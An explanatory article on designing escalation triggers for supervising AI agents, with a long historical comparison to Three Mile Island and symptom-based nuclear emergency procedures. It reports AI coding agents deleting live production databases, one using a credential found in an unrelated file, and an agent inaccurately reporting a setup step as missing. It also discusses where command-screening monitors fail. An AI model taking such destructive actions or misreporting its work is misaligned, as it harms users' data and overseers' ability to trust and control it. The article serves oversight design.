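# Symptom-Based and Scenario-Based Escalation Triggers for AI Oversight

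## What does it mean to trigger escalation by scenario or by symptom?

An escalation trigger is a condition that requires an AI agent's work to pause or pass to a human. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by doing things like running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. Its supervisor is the person who is responsible for that work and can stop it, correct it or take it over. A trigger can be based on a scenario, which is a specific failure someone has foreseen, or on a symptom, which is a reading that would look wrong whatever the failure turned out to be. Engineers outside AI have faced this choice for decades, most famously in nuclear power, where the industry rewrote its emergency procedures around instrument readings after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

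Agents need triggers because nobody can watch everything they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible once agents run long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action. A supervisor with several agents running for hours or days has to choose what to look at, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an escalation policy as a balance between the downside of interrupting and the risk of letting the agent continue. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions that such a policy can use, including uncertainty thresholds, novel situations, flags for high stakes and signs that a run is drifting off course.

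### One coding agent, three triggers

Suppose a company lets a coding agent maintain its booking software. The agent works on a test copy of the database, but it can also reach the production database, the live one that customers depend on. The company wants a human involved before the agent destroys customers' records, and it could write the trigger in three ways:

- as a scenario: "the agent is deleting a production database by mistake";
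- as a symptom: "stored records have fallen 5% in a minute";
- as an action gate, a rule that requires approval for a whole class of action: "any delete needs approval".

A scenario-based trigger works only if somebody has imagined the failure beforehand and somebody or something recognises it as it happens. Recognising the unwanted deletion of a live database, for example, requires knowing that the database is live and that nobody wanted it deleted. This amounts to a diagnosis, and both facts can be hard to establish. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a real case from April 24, 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent called Cursor hit a credential problem while working in the test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a chunk of cloud storage, using a digital key it had found in an unrelated file.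 The storage belonged to the live database, and one call erased the database and its backups in nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that an agent made by Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. Anyone listing scenarios in 2026 could therefore have included this one. But if Cursor had to judge whether the scenario applied, the trigger would have depended on the very fact the agent had wrong. A separate monitor with a register of live databases would do better, though it would still have to work out what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some idea of how hard that is. The company uses a classifier, a second model that screens the agent's commands before they run. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier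 identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

The symptom-based trigger needs much less knowledge when it runs, because a program only has to count records and compare the count with a limit. Somebody has to decide beforehand that the record count matters, learn how it varies in an ordinary week, and choose the limit. The trigger also fires only after records have started to disappear.

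An action gate fires before the action happens, whether or not anything is wrong. The software only has to recognize the type of command, such as a delete. The approver must then decide whether this particular delete is a good idea, perhaps after many similar prompts that day. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, but Anthropic interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without looking.

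### Setpoints, errors and warning time

The 5% in the example is a setpoint, the value of a reading at which a trigger fires. Moving it trades one kind of error for another. Imagine that the company looks back over 1,000 sessions in which every fall in the record count was harmless (an engineer clearing out test data, a monthly purge of expired bookings) and 20 in which the agent destroyed records that customers needed. The false alarm rate is the share of the harmless sessions in which the trigger fires. The miss rate is the share of the harmful ones in which it stays silent. With invented but plausible numbers:

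| Setpoint (fall in one minute) | Alarms in 1,000 harmless sessions | False alarm rate | Misses in 20 harmful sessions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 12% | 1 | 5% |
| 5% | 30 | 3% | 4 | 20% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.2% | 9 | 45% |

The same trade-off appears in measured systems. Anthropic reports that the first, fast stage of its classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and let through 6.6% of a small set of real dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

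A setpoint can also miss losses that stay below it but add up. If the agent deletes 4% of the remaining records every minute, the 5% trigger never fires, even though a third of the database is gone after ten minutes.

Warning time is the time between the trigger firing and the point when it is too late to prevent the harm. If an agent empties the database evenly over 20 minutes, the 5% trigger fires after one minute and leaves 19 minutes. At PocketOS, even if the records vanished steadily over the nine seconds, the count would have crossed 5% within half a second, leaving a human eight and a half seconds to read the alert, understand it and act. A monitor that checked once a minute would most likely have fired after everything was gone.

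Warning time depends on the surrounding system as much as on the trigger. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the cloud provider in the PocketOS case, explains that deletions made through its dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. The same deletions made through its programming interface took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour window to both routes. The same 5% trigger, which would have been useless in April, would now give a human nearly two days to reverse the deletion.

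### A published rule that mixes the types

Working rules seldom keep to one type. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook on building agents, gives this one, in which ∨ means "or":

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated probability that the agent will succeed, and $\tau_{\text{conf}}$ is the confidence threshold below which it must escalate. This condition is a symptom-based trigger because it applies whatever the reason for the low estimate. The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}}$ contains the actions that nobody can undo, so the middle condition is an action gate. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts financial transactions, deleting or overwriting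 data, and sending communications as irreversible. $B_{\text{auto}}$ is the amount the agent may spend without approval. The last condition is a gate if "cost" means the price of a proposed purchase, but a symptom-based trigger if it means a session's running total, which can rise for many reasons.

Suppose an agent has a confidence threshold of 0.9 and a budget of $50. If it proposes deleting an old log table, at a cost of $2 and with an estimated 97% chance of success, the rule triggers escalation solely because the action is a deletion. If it proposes a reversible settings change with an estimated 80% chance of success, the rule triggers escalation solely because confidence is below the threshold. The formula contains no scenarios, but Roitman's accompanying text adds tasks outside the agent's scope and breaches of safety rules, and a list of scenarios could be added there. *Think Before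 You Act* (2026) proposes a similar mixture, with escalation if a rule prohibits the action, if the action is irreversible, or if the agent cannot settle whether it is permissible.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the confidence threshold for escalation from two costs. Escalating costs a fixed amount of human labour, $c_\ell$. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, so with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,c_w$. Escalation is cheaper when $c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w$, or $p < 1 - c_\ell/c_w$. If a check costs $5 and an error $100, the agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 95%. If the error costs $50,000, the threshold rises to 99.99%, and the agent should almost always ask. A gate on irreversible actions can therefore be seen as a confidence threshold set very high because errors are so expensive.

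The gate also does not rely on the agent's estimate, so it still stops an agent whose misplaced confidence would carry it past a confidence threshold. *Act or Escalate?* also proves that a systematic bias in the agent's estimates raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

### The case for scenarios and the case for symptoms

Because a scenario is specific, the company can rehearse it by copying the database, having an agent issue the fatal command to the copy, and seeing whether the trigger fires. It can also write down the remedy beforehand (revoke the key, restore last night's backup, check the neighbouring databases), so that the person who takes the call starts with instructions. The nuclear industry valued its event-based procedures for the same reason. They let the writer set down the most suitable actions for each accident, as the IAEA's *Developments in the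 Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) observed, provided that the operators could tell which accident they were in.

Scenario triggers can also catch problems that symptoms reveal too late or not at all. In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, which draws on years of on-call work at Google, Ewaschuk strongly favors alerting on symptoms but accepts alerts on causes when the symptom would appear only after the damage, as when a service runs out of storage, or when a known fault is too small to stand out from the noise. If a service tolerates one failed request in 10,000, its failure rate won't reveal a fault that spoils one in 100,000. Likewise, an agent that wrongly deletes one customer a day will never set off a 5% trigger.

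Symptom-based triggers can catch failures that nobody listed as scenarios. Records can disappear because an agent misread an instruction, an attacker planted an instruction, a data migration failed halfway, two agents each deleted records the other still needed, or a disk died. One trigger on the record count covers all of these causes and any that nobody thought of. Listing scenarios becomes even less practical when faults combine. Twenty possible faults yield 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and no company will write and rehearse a response to each. The IAEA made this point about nuclear reactors, whose older procedures mainly covered single initiating events. Procedures based on plant readings could also cover multiple failures and events that nobody had diagnosed.

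Ewaschuk also argues that alerting on causes creates extra upkeep. A team has to catch the symptom anyway, so an alert on the cause is one more rule to tune, and it may fire when nothing is wrong, for instance when engineers are deliberately retiring a database server. Alerting on symptoms also means the operator doesn't have to diagnose the cause when diagnosis is hardest.

How many kinds of failure a symptom-based trigger catches depends on what it measures. A trigger on record count would miss an agent overwriting every phone number with a blank, because the count wouldn't change. A trigger on failed customer lookups might catch that, along with missing records and crashed servers, but it would fire later, after customers had been affected. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* points out that in a layered system, one person's symptom is another person's cause. For example, slow database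 reads are a symptom to the database engineer but a cause of the slow website to the engineer one layer up. Whether something counts as a symptom therefore depends on which harm the supervisor cares about, and the designer has to choose how close to that harm to place the trigger.

### What sets off a handover, and what happens next

Some of these advantages apply to the trigger for a handover and others to the response that follows. A designer can therefore combine the two approaches, using a symptom-based trigger to cover unlisted causes and a scenario-based response to tell the human what to do.

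The IAEA treated the two separately. Whichever type of procedure a plant used, operators could enter it on a few fixed signals, chiefly the automatic shutdown of the reactor. The first procedure was meant to work without detailed knowledge of what had started the problem, and operators diagnosed the cause after taking the immediate actions. The booking company could likewise suspend the agent's credentials and block further changes to the database when the record count falls 5%, whatever the cause. Once the losses had stopped, a human would find out whether the agent, a migration or a disk had caused them, and pick the matching recovery plan.

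A trigger doesn't have to bring in a human immediately. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. A human is brought in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, so a single false alarm just makes the agent retry. A human who does step in doesn't have to take over completely. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines a recorded coding session in which the agent looked for a script in the wrong place and later reported a setup step as missing when the source code contained it. After the first mistake, the supervisor might take control, check the agent's later claims more closely, or let it continue.

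Choosing among such responses often requires a diagnosis, which the trigger did not need. Roitman distinguishes three kinds of struggling agent. One is stuck and may need a different approach, another is working on doubtful assumptions that somebody needs to verify, and a third lacks a necessary capability, so further attempts won't help. A reading such as "no progress in the last three steps" could come from the first or the third. Roitman therefore wants the agent to accompany its alarm with the original task, what it has tried, the evidence behind the escalation, and a saved state from which the work can resume.

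## Why did event-based emergency procedures fail in the nuclear industry?

Event-based procedures worked only if reactor operators could tell which accident was happening. On March 28, 1979, a licensed crew of four at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania could not identify the accident for more than two hours, and the reactor core overheated in the meantime.

### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

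The plant's second unit was a pressurised water reactor. Pumps push water through the core, where the uranium fuel heats it, and then through steam generators, where it heats a separate loop of water. The water in this second loop boils, and its steam drives the turbine. The water around the fuel must not boil, so the pressuriser, a tank that is roughly half water and half steam, keeps it at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

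Dropping control rods into the core stops fission almost at once, but the radioactive material in the core keeps giving off heat. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), put this decay heat at 6% of the heat of fission. A reactor that had been producing 2,500 megawatts of heat would still produce about 150. If too much water boils away, the top of the core is left uncovered. At around 2,200°F (1,200°C), the fuel's metal casing begins to react with steam, which damages the fuel and produces hydrogen.

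### One procedure for each accident

In the 1970s, an operator in an emergency used the alarms and gauges to decide which accident was happening, then opened the procedure for it. Hitchler, Sharp and colleagues (1980), in *NUREG-0578 2.1.9.c Transient and Accident Analysis*, reviewed one such set of procedures, written by the reactor builder Westinghouse for its plants. E-0 covered diagnosis, E-1 a loss of reactor coolant, E-2 a break on the steam side and E-3 a burst tube in a steam generator. An operator who misdiagnosed the accident would therefore follow instructions for a different one.

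Licensing rules shaped which accidents the industry studied. Applicants only had to analyse single failures, and the President's Commission found that regulators and industry had become preoccupied with the largest, the break of a huge cooling pipe. Such a break develops too fast for people to respond, so automatic equipment has to deal with it. Small leaks received much less analysis, even though they develop slowly and leave far more to the operators.

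### Two hours and 22 minutes with an open valve

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The water around the core heated up and expanded, which raised its pressure. A relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened to let off steam, and the control rods dropped eight seconds into the event. All of this was normal, but the valve stuck open when it should have closed at 13 seconds, and reactor water began to drain away.

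A light on the control panel showed only that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

Two minutes in, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, which was rising. They had learned to read a high level as a sign that the whole system had plenty of water. They had also learned to avoid filling the system completely, because that makes pressure hard to control and can damage equipment. Within a few minutes they shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

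The pressuriser's water gauge was misleading because steam bubbles forming around the core pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser. The gauge rose even as the system lost water, and the operators responded by draining off more.

Several other readings pointed to a leak, but the crew explained them away or missed what they meant. The pipe leading from the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), but it had run hot for weeks because of a small leak, and shift supervisor William Zewe expected it to take time to cool after the valve had opened. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. Shortly after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared the pumps would be damaged and had turned off all four by 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

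At 6:22 the crew closed a backup valve behind the stuck one, possibly without having diagnosed the leak. According to one account, a question from the reactor supplier's representative on a conference call prompted them to do it. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified at one point that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the valve, and at another that the crew could not think of anything else to do.

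By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been dry, and later calculations put the hottest parts at 3,500 to 4,000°F (1,900 to 2,200°C) or more. The operators did not restore sustained high-flow injection until 8:26. By then the station manager, Gary Miller, knew from the radiation readings that fuel had been damaged, but he later testified that he had not really believed the core was substantially uncovered. That afternoon hydrogen exploded inside the reactor building. Staff attributed the thud to a ventilation damper and thought the jump in pressure on a chart might be an instrument fault.

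The President's Commission on Three Mile Island concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the injection pumps running. They did not need to know about the valve to do this, because falling pressure combined with a steady temperature was reason enough to keep injecting, whatever the cause. But the operators were also following a symptom when they cut the flow. They relied on the pressuriser level, which no longer showed how much coolant was in the reactor system. Basing a response on readings helps only if somebody has worked out how those readings behave in a real accident.

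### What was wrong with the procedures

Three Mile Island had an emergency procedure for a relief valve stuck open. According to the President's Commission, the procedure left out the essential point that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the backup valve. The procedure for a loss of coolant included the utility's misreading of an analysis by the supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. Other procedures contained small errors of substance, typing mistakes and imprecise terms. The Commission judged that the procedures relevant to the accident were confusing, and that operators could read them as calling for the actions they took.

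The plant also had, in effect, two symptom-based triggers for this fault. One procedure took a drain pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another required the operators to close the backup valve at 130°F. But the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks without anyone closing the valve, and Zewe had seen about 198°F in the logs, just below the higher threshold. Because the readings were this high in normal operation, the crew had learned to disregard them long before the accident.

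Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, studied the first 150 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions. They found it unclear which procedures applied to which situations. The instructions seldom described how the plant should respond to a step, so an operator following the wrong procedure got little warning. They thought the main weakness was that the procedures depended on a correct diagnosis but gave operators very little help and no systematic way to reach one.

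### Training, control room and instruments

Candidates from Three Mile Island had scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing exams, and their training programme met the NRC's standard. But Malone and colleagues found that only 5% of training time went on simulators, which they considered the best way to learn diagnosis. The simulator could not reproduce the conditions of the accident, and the programme did not prepare operators for two systems failing independently. Training had also given operators the habit of protecting the pressuriser level.

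The control room's alarms and displays made a difficult diagnosis harder. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. Malone and colleagues calculated that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels.

The instruments also had faults. No light showed the actual position of the relief valve. The panel displayed pressure and temperature separately and did not directly indicate boiling, so the operators had to infer it from the two readings amid the alarms.

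The blame is hard to divide among these causes because fixing almost any one of them might have saved the core. A sensor on the valve would have corrected the diagnosis. With training on how the pressuriser behaves during such a leak, the crew could have kept the pumps running without a new procedure. A better event-based procedure for a stuck valve would probably have helped less, since the crew had no reason to consult it while they believed the valve was shut. The accident is therefore good evidence that event-based procedures fail when diagnosis fails, but weaker evidence that the procedures were the main cause.

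### The warning from Davis-Besse

Another crew had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost the water supply to a steam generator. The reactor's relief valve opened and stuck open. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut the emergency injection, but they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, and the event had no serious consequences.

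Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that training by the supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, led both crews into the error. The company taught operators to control injection by the pressuriser level, and trainees could fail a certification exam for breaking this rule. The rule was sound for a leak in the water-filled part of the system but wrong for a leak from the steam at the top of the pressuriser, a case the supplier had not correctly analysed. At Davis-Besse, five licensed operators either took part in the decision to stop the injection or went along with it.

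Two memos from November 1977 show how Babcock & Wilcox began to overlook the lesson of the Davis-Besse incident. An engineer named Kelly asked colleagues what they thought of giving operators guidelines for injection, but did not point out that level and pressure had moved in opposite directions. In reply, a colleague named Walters defended the operators' response as consistent with their training and assumed that level and pressure would move together during a loss of coolant, which the incident had just disproved.

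Stronger warnings followed. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, strongly urged the company to issue clear new instructions. A company memo warned that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official raised the danger of operator error in January 1978. That April, an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis and waited nine months for an answer. The President's Commission found that neither the supplier nor the NRC had passed the warnings on to other plants. Even if they had, the warnings might have struggled to get through at Three Mile Island, where analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants and the training department held one two-hour class a year on them.

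Derivan also suspects that the official investigators deliberately left out the supplier's ignorance, partly because of a coming lawsuit. He offers no document to support this, and the President's Commission did write that the lack of understanding extended to the NRC, the utility and its suppliers. His narrower claim, that the operators followed their training, is much better supported, because two crews who had never worked together made the same choice and the Walters memo endorsed it before the meltdown.

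A list of accident scenarios is supposed to improve through incidents like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977. Someone has to identify the new scenario correctly and tell everyone who has the list, and both steps stalled after Davis-Besse.

### Why a longer list would not have been enough

Even a list that learned from every incident would run into the same problem of combinations as the booking company's list of scenarios. For a plant with 30 single faults, the number of pairs and triples is

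$$\binom{30}{2} = \frac{30 \times 29}{2} = 435, \qquad \binom{30}{3} = \frac{30 \times 29 \times 28}{6} = 4{,}060.$$

A team writing one procedure a week would need about 86 years to cover them. The order of events can also matter, since a valve that sticks before the power fails may call for a different response than one that sticks afterwards. Counting every order separately turns the 4,060 triples into 24,360 sequences.

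The best objection to the argument is that many combinations are impossible or make no difference. Hitchler and colleagues examined this with event trees, diagrams that start from one fault and branch each time a safety system works or fails. A tree with $n$ headings, counting the initial fault, has $2^{n-1}$ paths. Their example has four headings (a small leak, electric power, reactor shutdown and backup water for the steam generators) and so eight paths. But if the power fails, the core will eventually run dry whether or not the other two systems work, so four of the paths can be merged into one, leaving five.

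After this kind of pruning, Hitchler and colleagues concluded that Westinghouse's instructions fully covered the accidents its plants were designed to withstand, along with a number of others. This answers the claim that nobody could ever write enough procedures, but the operator still has to find the right one, and the study found combinations of accidents that needed extra links between procedures. For example, a break on the steam side can force water out through the relief valves, which may then fail to close. For this one combination, the study recommended adding a caution to E-2 to check the valves and go straight to E-1 if they had stuck open.

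The central fault at Three Mile Island, the stuck valve, had a procedure, so the accident was not a rare combination of faults missing from the list. A second fault, closed valves on the backup water supply to the steam generators, lasted eight minutes and had no significant effect on the outcome, although the President's Commission found that it distracted the operators while they were looking for the main problem. A list of procedures handles simultaneous faults poorly, partly because there are too many combinations to write down and partly because each fault makes the others harder to recognise.

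### The regulator's response

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a task force in May 1979, according to its *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report*, and the team issued its first recommendations that July. These included the call for accident analysis that Hitchler and colleagues were answering. At the end of October 1980, the NRC collected the approved post-accident requirements in NUREG-0737. Item I.C.1, on procedures for accidents and lesser disturbances, required guidance that accounted for multiple failures and operator errors, which had been largely missing from the single-failure analyses used in licensing.

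Plants could have met that demand by keeping event-based procedures and improving the diagnosis. Westinghouse's revised instructions did some of this, with better diagnostic steps and warnings about misdiagnosis. The other option, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon moved toward, was to make the first response depend less on diagnosis. The commission's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1983) replaced the requirements of item I.C.1 and called for "function oriented" procedures, another name for symptom-based ones.

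The same document required a display of critical plant readings, chosen partly for rare events that operators might misdiagnose. It called for plants to coordinate the new procedures with that display, operator training and a review of the control room. This coordination made sense because the accident had many causes, but it also meant that any later safety improvement would be hard to credit to the procedures alone.

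## How do symptom-based procedures work in a reactor control room?

After Three Mile Island, American plants organised their new procedures around critical safety functions, the things that must keep working for a reactor to stay safe. The Farley plant in Alabama used six. Operators checked each function using a few instrument readings and followed the instructions that matched the results, even if nobody knew what had broken.

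### From three barriers to six functions

*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) derives the functions from the physical barriers that keep radioactive material away from the public. The innermost barrier is the fuel and its metal casing, the second is the vessel and pipes of the reactor coolant system, and the third is the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Distance from towns also protects people, but it falls under the site's emergency plan rather than the operators' procedures.

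For each barrier, the engineers worked out what has to keep working if the barrier is to survive:

| Function, in order of priority | What it means | Barrier it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Subcriticality | The chain reaction has stopped and stays stopped | Fuel |
| Core cooling | Enough water reaches the fuel to carry its heat away | Fuel |
| Heat sink | The steam generators have enough water to take heat out of the reactor coolant | Fuel, coolant system |
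| Integrity | The reactor vessel is safe from sudden chilling, and from high pressure while its walls are cold | Coolant system |
| Containment | Conditions inside the building do not threaten its walls | Containment |
| Inventory | The coolant system is neither short of water nor overfull | Fuel, coolant system |

The order mostly follows the barriers from the inside out. Subcriticality comes first because the emergency cooling equipment can remove only decay heat, and a core still producing fission power would overwhelm it. Integrity is on the list because years of radiation make the vessel's steel brittle, so cold water or high pressure at the wrong moment could crack it.

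Inventory comes last because it covers the milder cases, in which there is enough water to cool the core but the amount is outside normal limits. A dangerous shortage of water, like the loss of coolant that destroyed the core at Three Mile Island, falls under core cooling.

The derivation is meant to avoid having to list every possible accident. Radioactive material from the core can reach the public only by getting through the barriers, so procedures that protect the barriers should also cover accidents nobody has described. The engineers still had to list the ways each barrier can fail, and they could have missed one, but that list is far shorter than a list of accidents. Different engineers produce different sets of functions. According to the Farley document, most of these differences are a matter of wording, and the real test is whether a set is complete.

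Operators can keep all six functions satisfied even when a barrier has failed. If the largest coolant pipe breaks in two, for example, the coolant system no longer works as a barrier and operators cannot restore it. They then use the functions to protect the fuel and the containment.

### How a status tree works

Each function has a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no checks on instrument readings. The operator starts at the same point every time and leaves by exactly one exit, which has one of four colours:

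- red means the function is in jeopardy and the operator must act immediately;
- orange means a severe challenge that needs prompt action;
- yellow means the function is not fully satisfied, and the operator may choose to act;
- green means no action is needed.

Every exit except green names a function restoration procedure. FRP-C.1, for example, is the first such procedure for core cooling, and the number 1 always marks the procedure for a red exit.

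The subcriticality tree starts by checking whether nuclear power is below 5%. If it is not, the exit is red and the operator goes to FRP-S.1. The engineers chose 5% partly because operators can read it clearly on the meter. If power is below 5%, the tree next checks whether a more sensitive instrument shows the neutron level rising. A rise gives an orange exit, because the reactor will soon be producing power again unless someone intervenes.

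The remaining checks detect a shutdown that is going less well than it should. After a normal shutdown, the neutron level falls by 0.3 decades (factors of ten) per minute, so it roughly halves every minute ($10^{-0.3} \approx 0.5$). If it falls by less than 0.2 decades (about 37%) per minute, the exit is yellow. The operator doesn't need to know whether a control rod has jammed or the coolant contains too little boron, which absorbs neutrons.

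### The core cooling tree

The core cooling tree uses thermocouples, which are temperature sensors, just above the fuel. It also uses the coolant pressure, because water boils at a higher temperature under pressure. The gap between the boiling point and the actual temperature is called subcooling:

$$\Delta T_{\text{sub}} = T_{\text{boil}}(p) - T_{\text{core exit}}$$

At Farley the operator worked through three checks:

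1. If at least five thermocouples read above 1,200°F (649°C), the exit is red and the operator goes to FRP-C.1.
2. Otherwise, if subcooling is more than 23°F (13°C), the exit is green.
3. If subcooling is smaller than that, the exit is orange when at least five thermocouples read above 700°F (371°C) and yellow when they do not.

At a pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 545°F. A core exit temperature of 500°F leaves 45°F of subcooling, so the status is green. At 530°F the margin is only 15°F and the status is yellow. At 720°F it is orange, and at 1,250°F it is red.

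The setpoints correspond to physical conditions in the core. Water at 700°F has turned to steam at any pressure the coolant system is designed to hold, so an orange exit means that steam hotter than its boiling point is leaving the core. By 1,200°F, most of the liquid water is gone. The tree requires five thermocouples because a broken one can read too high, and the crew should not take drastic action based on a single faulty sensor.

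The subcooling setpoint also depends on conditions inside the containment. When the building is hot, wet or radioactive enough to make the instruments less reliable, the required margin rises from 23°F to 189°F at Unit 1 and 223°F at Unit 2. The larger margin guards against a false green but produces more false alarms. For example, water at 400°F and 1,000 pounds per square inch is 145°F below boiling, but Unit 1's status would be yellow under the 189°F margin. Farley planned modifications to cut the margin to about 78°F, which would make the same reading green.

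### When two functions are in trouble

A serious accident can turn several trees red or orange at once, so the designers fixed the order of response in advance. Operators deal with all the reds first, in the order of the trees, then the oranges and then the yellows. A red for containment is therefore handled before an orange for core cooling, even though the core cooling tree comes earlier in the order.

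Suppose a reactor has shut down normally but is losing its cooling. Six core exit thermocouples read 720°F. The water level in every steam generator has dropped below 6% on the gauge, and only 200 gallons a minute are flowing in.

The subcriticality tree is green. The core cooling tree is orange, but the operator doesn't start its procedure yet, because a later tree might be red. On the heat sink tree, the operator first checks whether the water level in at least one steam generator is above 6%. None is, so the operator checks whether the generators are receiving more than 377 gallons of water a minute. They are receiving only 200, so the result is red. The operator stops any recovery procedure under way and starts FRP-H.1, the procedure for a lost heat sink.

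If five thermocouples then pass 1,200°F, core cooling turns red too. It comes before heat sink in the list, so the operator leaves FRP-H.1 and starts FRP-C.1.

A yellow exit would not have forced either change. Yellow is a useful early warning, but it leaves the operator to decide whether to continue the current recovery or start restoring the affected function.

### What the trees would have shown at Three Mile Island

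*TMI-2* (Rempe and Knudson, 2013) reviews how the instruments at Three Mile Island performed and what they recorded. Applying Farley's trees to that record gives a rough idea of when operators using them would have had to act. The two plants had different steam generators, so Farley's exact setpoints for water level and flow do not apply to Three Mile Island. The core cooling setpoints are more applicable because they depend mainly on the properties of water and overheated fuel.

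| Minutes into the accident | Conditions in the plant | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Both steam generators have boiled dry, and closed valves still block their backup water | Heat sink red |
| 6 | A mixture of steam and water is leaving the core | Core cooling yellow |
| 102–110 | The last coolant pumps have stopped, and the pipes leaving the core contain steam above its boiling point | Core cooling yellow, turning orange once five thermocouples pass 700°F |
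| 114–120 | The top of the core begins to uncover | Core cooling yellow or orange |
| 150–165 | Temperatures in the core probably reach 1,970°F (1,077°C) | Core cooling probably red |
| 240–300 | An engineer's hand measurements exceed 2,190°F (1,200°C) at seven places | Core cooling red |

The red status for heat sink would have sent the crew to the steam generators first, but they opened the closed valves two minutes later anyway. The yellow status for core cooling mattered much more, because it would have appeared almost two hours before the core began to uncover. According to *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2*, operators should keep emergency injection running when subcooling is lost, which is the opposite of what the Three Mile Island crew did.

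But the status was only yellow, and a crew trained to avoid overfilling the system could have carried on as before. The status trees would have helped most if training had also taught the crew to take a loss of subcooling seriously.

A red status for core cooling would have come too late to prevent damage, but it could still have been useful. Even if it had appeared only at 165 minutes, the crew would have seen it about 100 minutes before they restored sustained high-flow injection.

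The system would still have used the pressuriser level, which misled the crew. Farley's inventory tree uses it along with the temperature at the top of the reactor vessel. But the core cooling tree does not use it, and core cooling comes first when both trees are yellow, so the more reliable evidence would have taken priority over the misleading gauge.

All of this assumes readings that the crew did not have in usable form, including a direct display of subcooling. The plant had 52 core exit thermocouples of a type that can measure temperatures well above 1,200°F, but the computer's scale stopped at 700°F. An operator relying on the computer could have seen readings go off the scale around the orange setpoint, but could not have told orange from red. The high readings in the table come from an engineer who measured the sensors' voltages by hand between 8:00 and 9:00 a.m.

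The historical record also has gaps. At 167 minutes the operators cleared the alarm printer's backlog to get current information, which erased the alarms from the previous hour and a half. As a result, nobody can say exactly when five thermocouples passed 700°F or 1,200°F.

The replay is also an easy test of the trees, because their designers already knew about Three Mile Island. It shows that the trees address the mistake made there, but not how well they would work in an accident the designers had not studied.

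### Why plants kept their event-based procedures

American plants kept diagnosing accidents, although the trees work without a diagnosis. In NUREG-0899, its guidelines for writing emergency procedures, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for function-oriented procedures but allowed actions for specific events, as long as operators also monitored the safety functions. More than two decades later, a review plan from the NRC (2005) still required plants that wrote their own guidelines to order the steps so that operators could follow them without first diagnosing the event.

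At Farley, operators tried event-based recovery first. After an automatic shutdown, they opened a general procedure, EEP-0, and checked that the safety equipment had started. They then followed a short diagnostic sequence. If the readings matched a known accident, such as a burst steam generator tube, they switched to the procedure for that accident and began monitoring the status trees. If nothing matched, they stayed in EEP-0 and monitored the trees.

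Event-based procedures remained in use because they are the most efficient way to recover the plant when the operator can match its condition to one of them, according to Westinghouse's *Design Process of the Farley Status Tree Monitoring System Displays*. For example, when a steam generator tube bursts, an operator who knows which generator is affected can isolate it, while one who knows only that water is being lost has to keep replacing the water.

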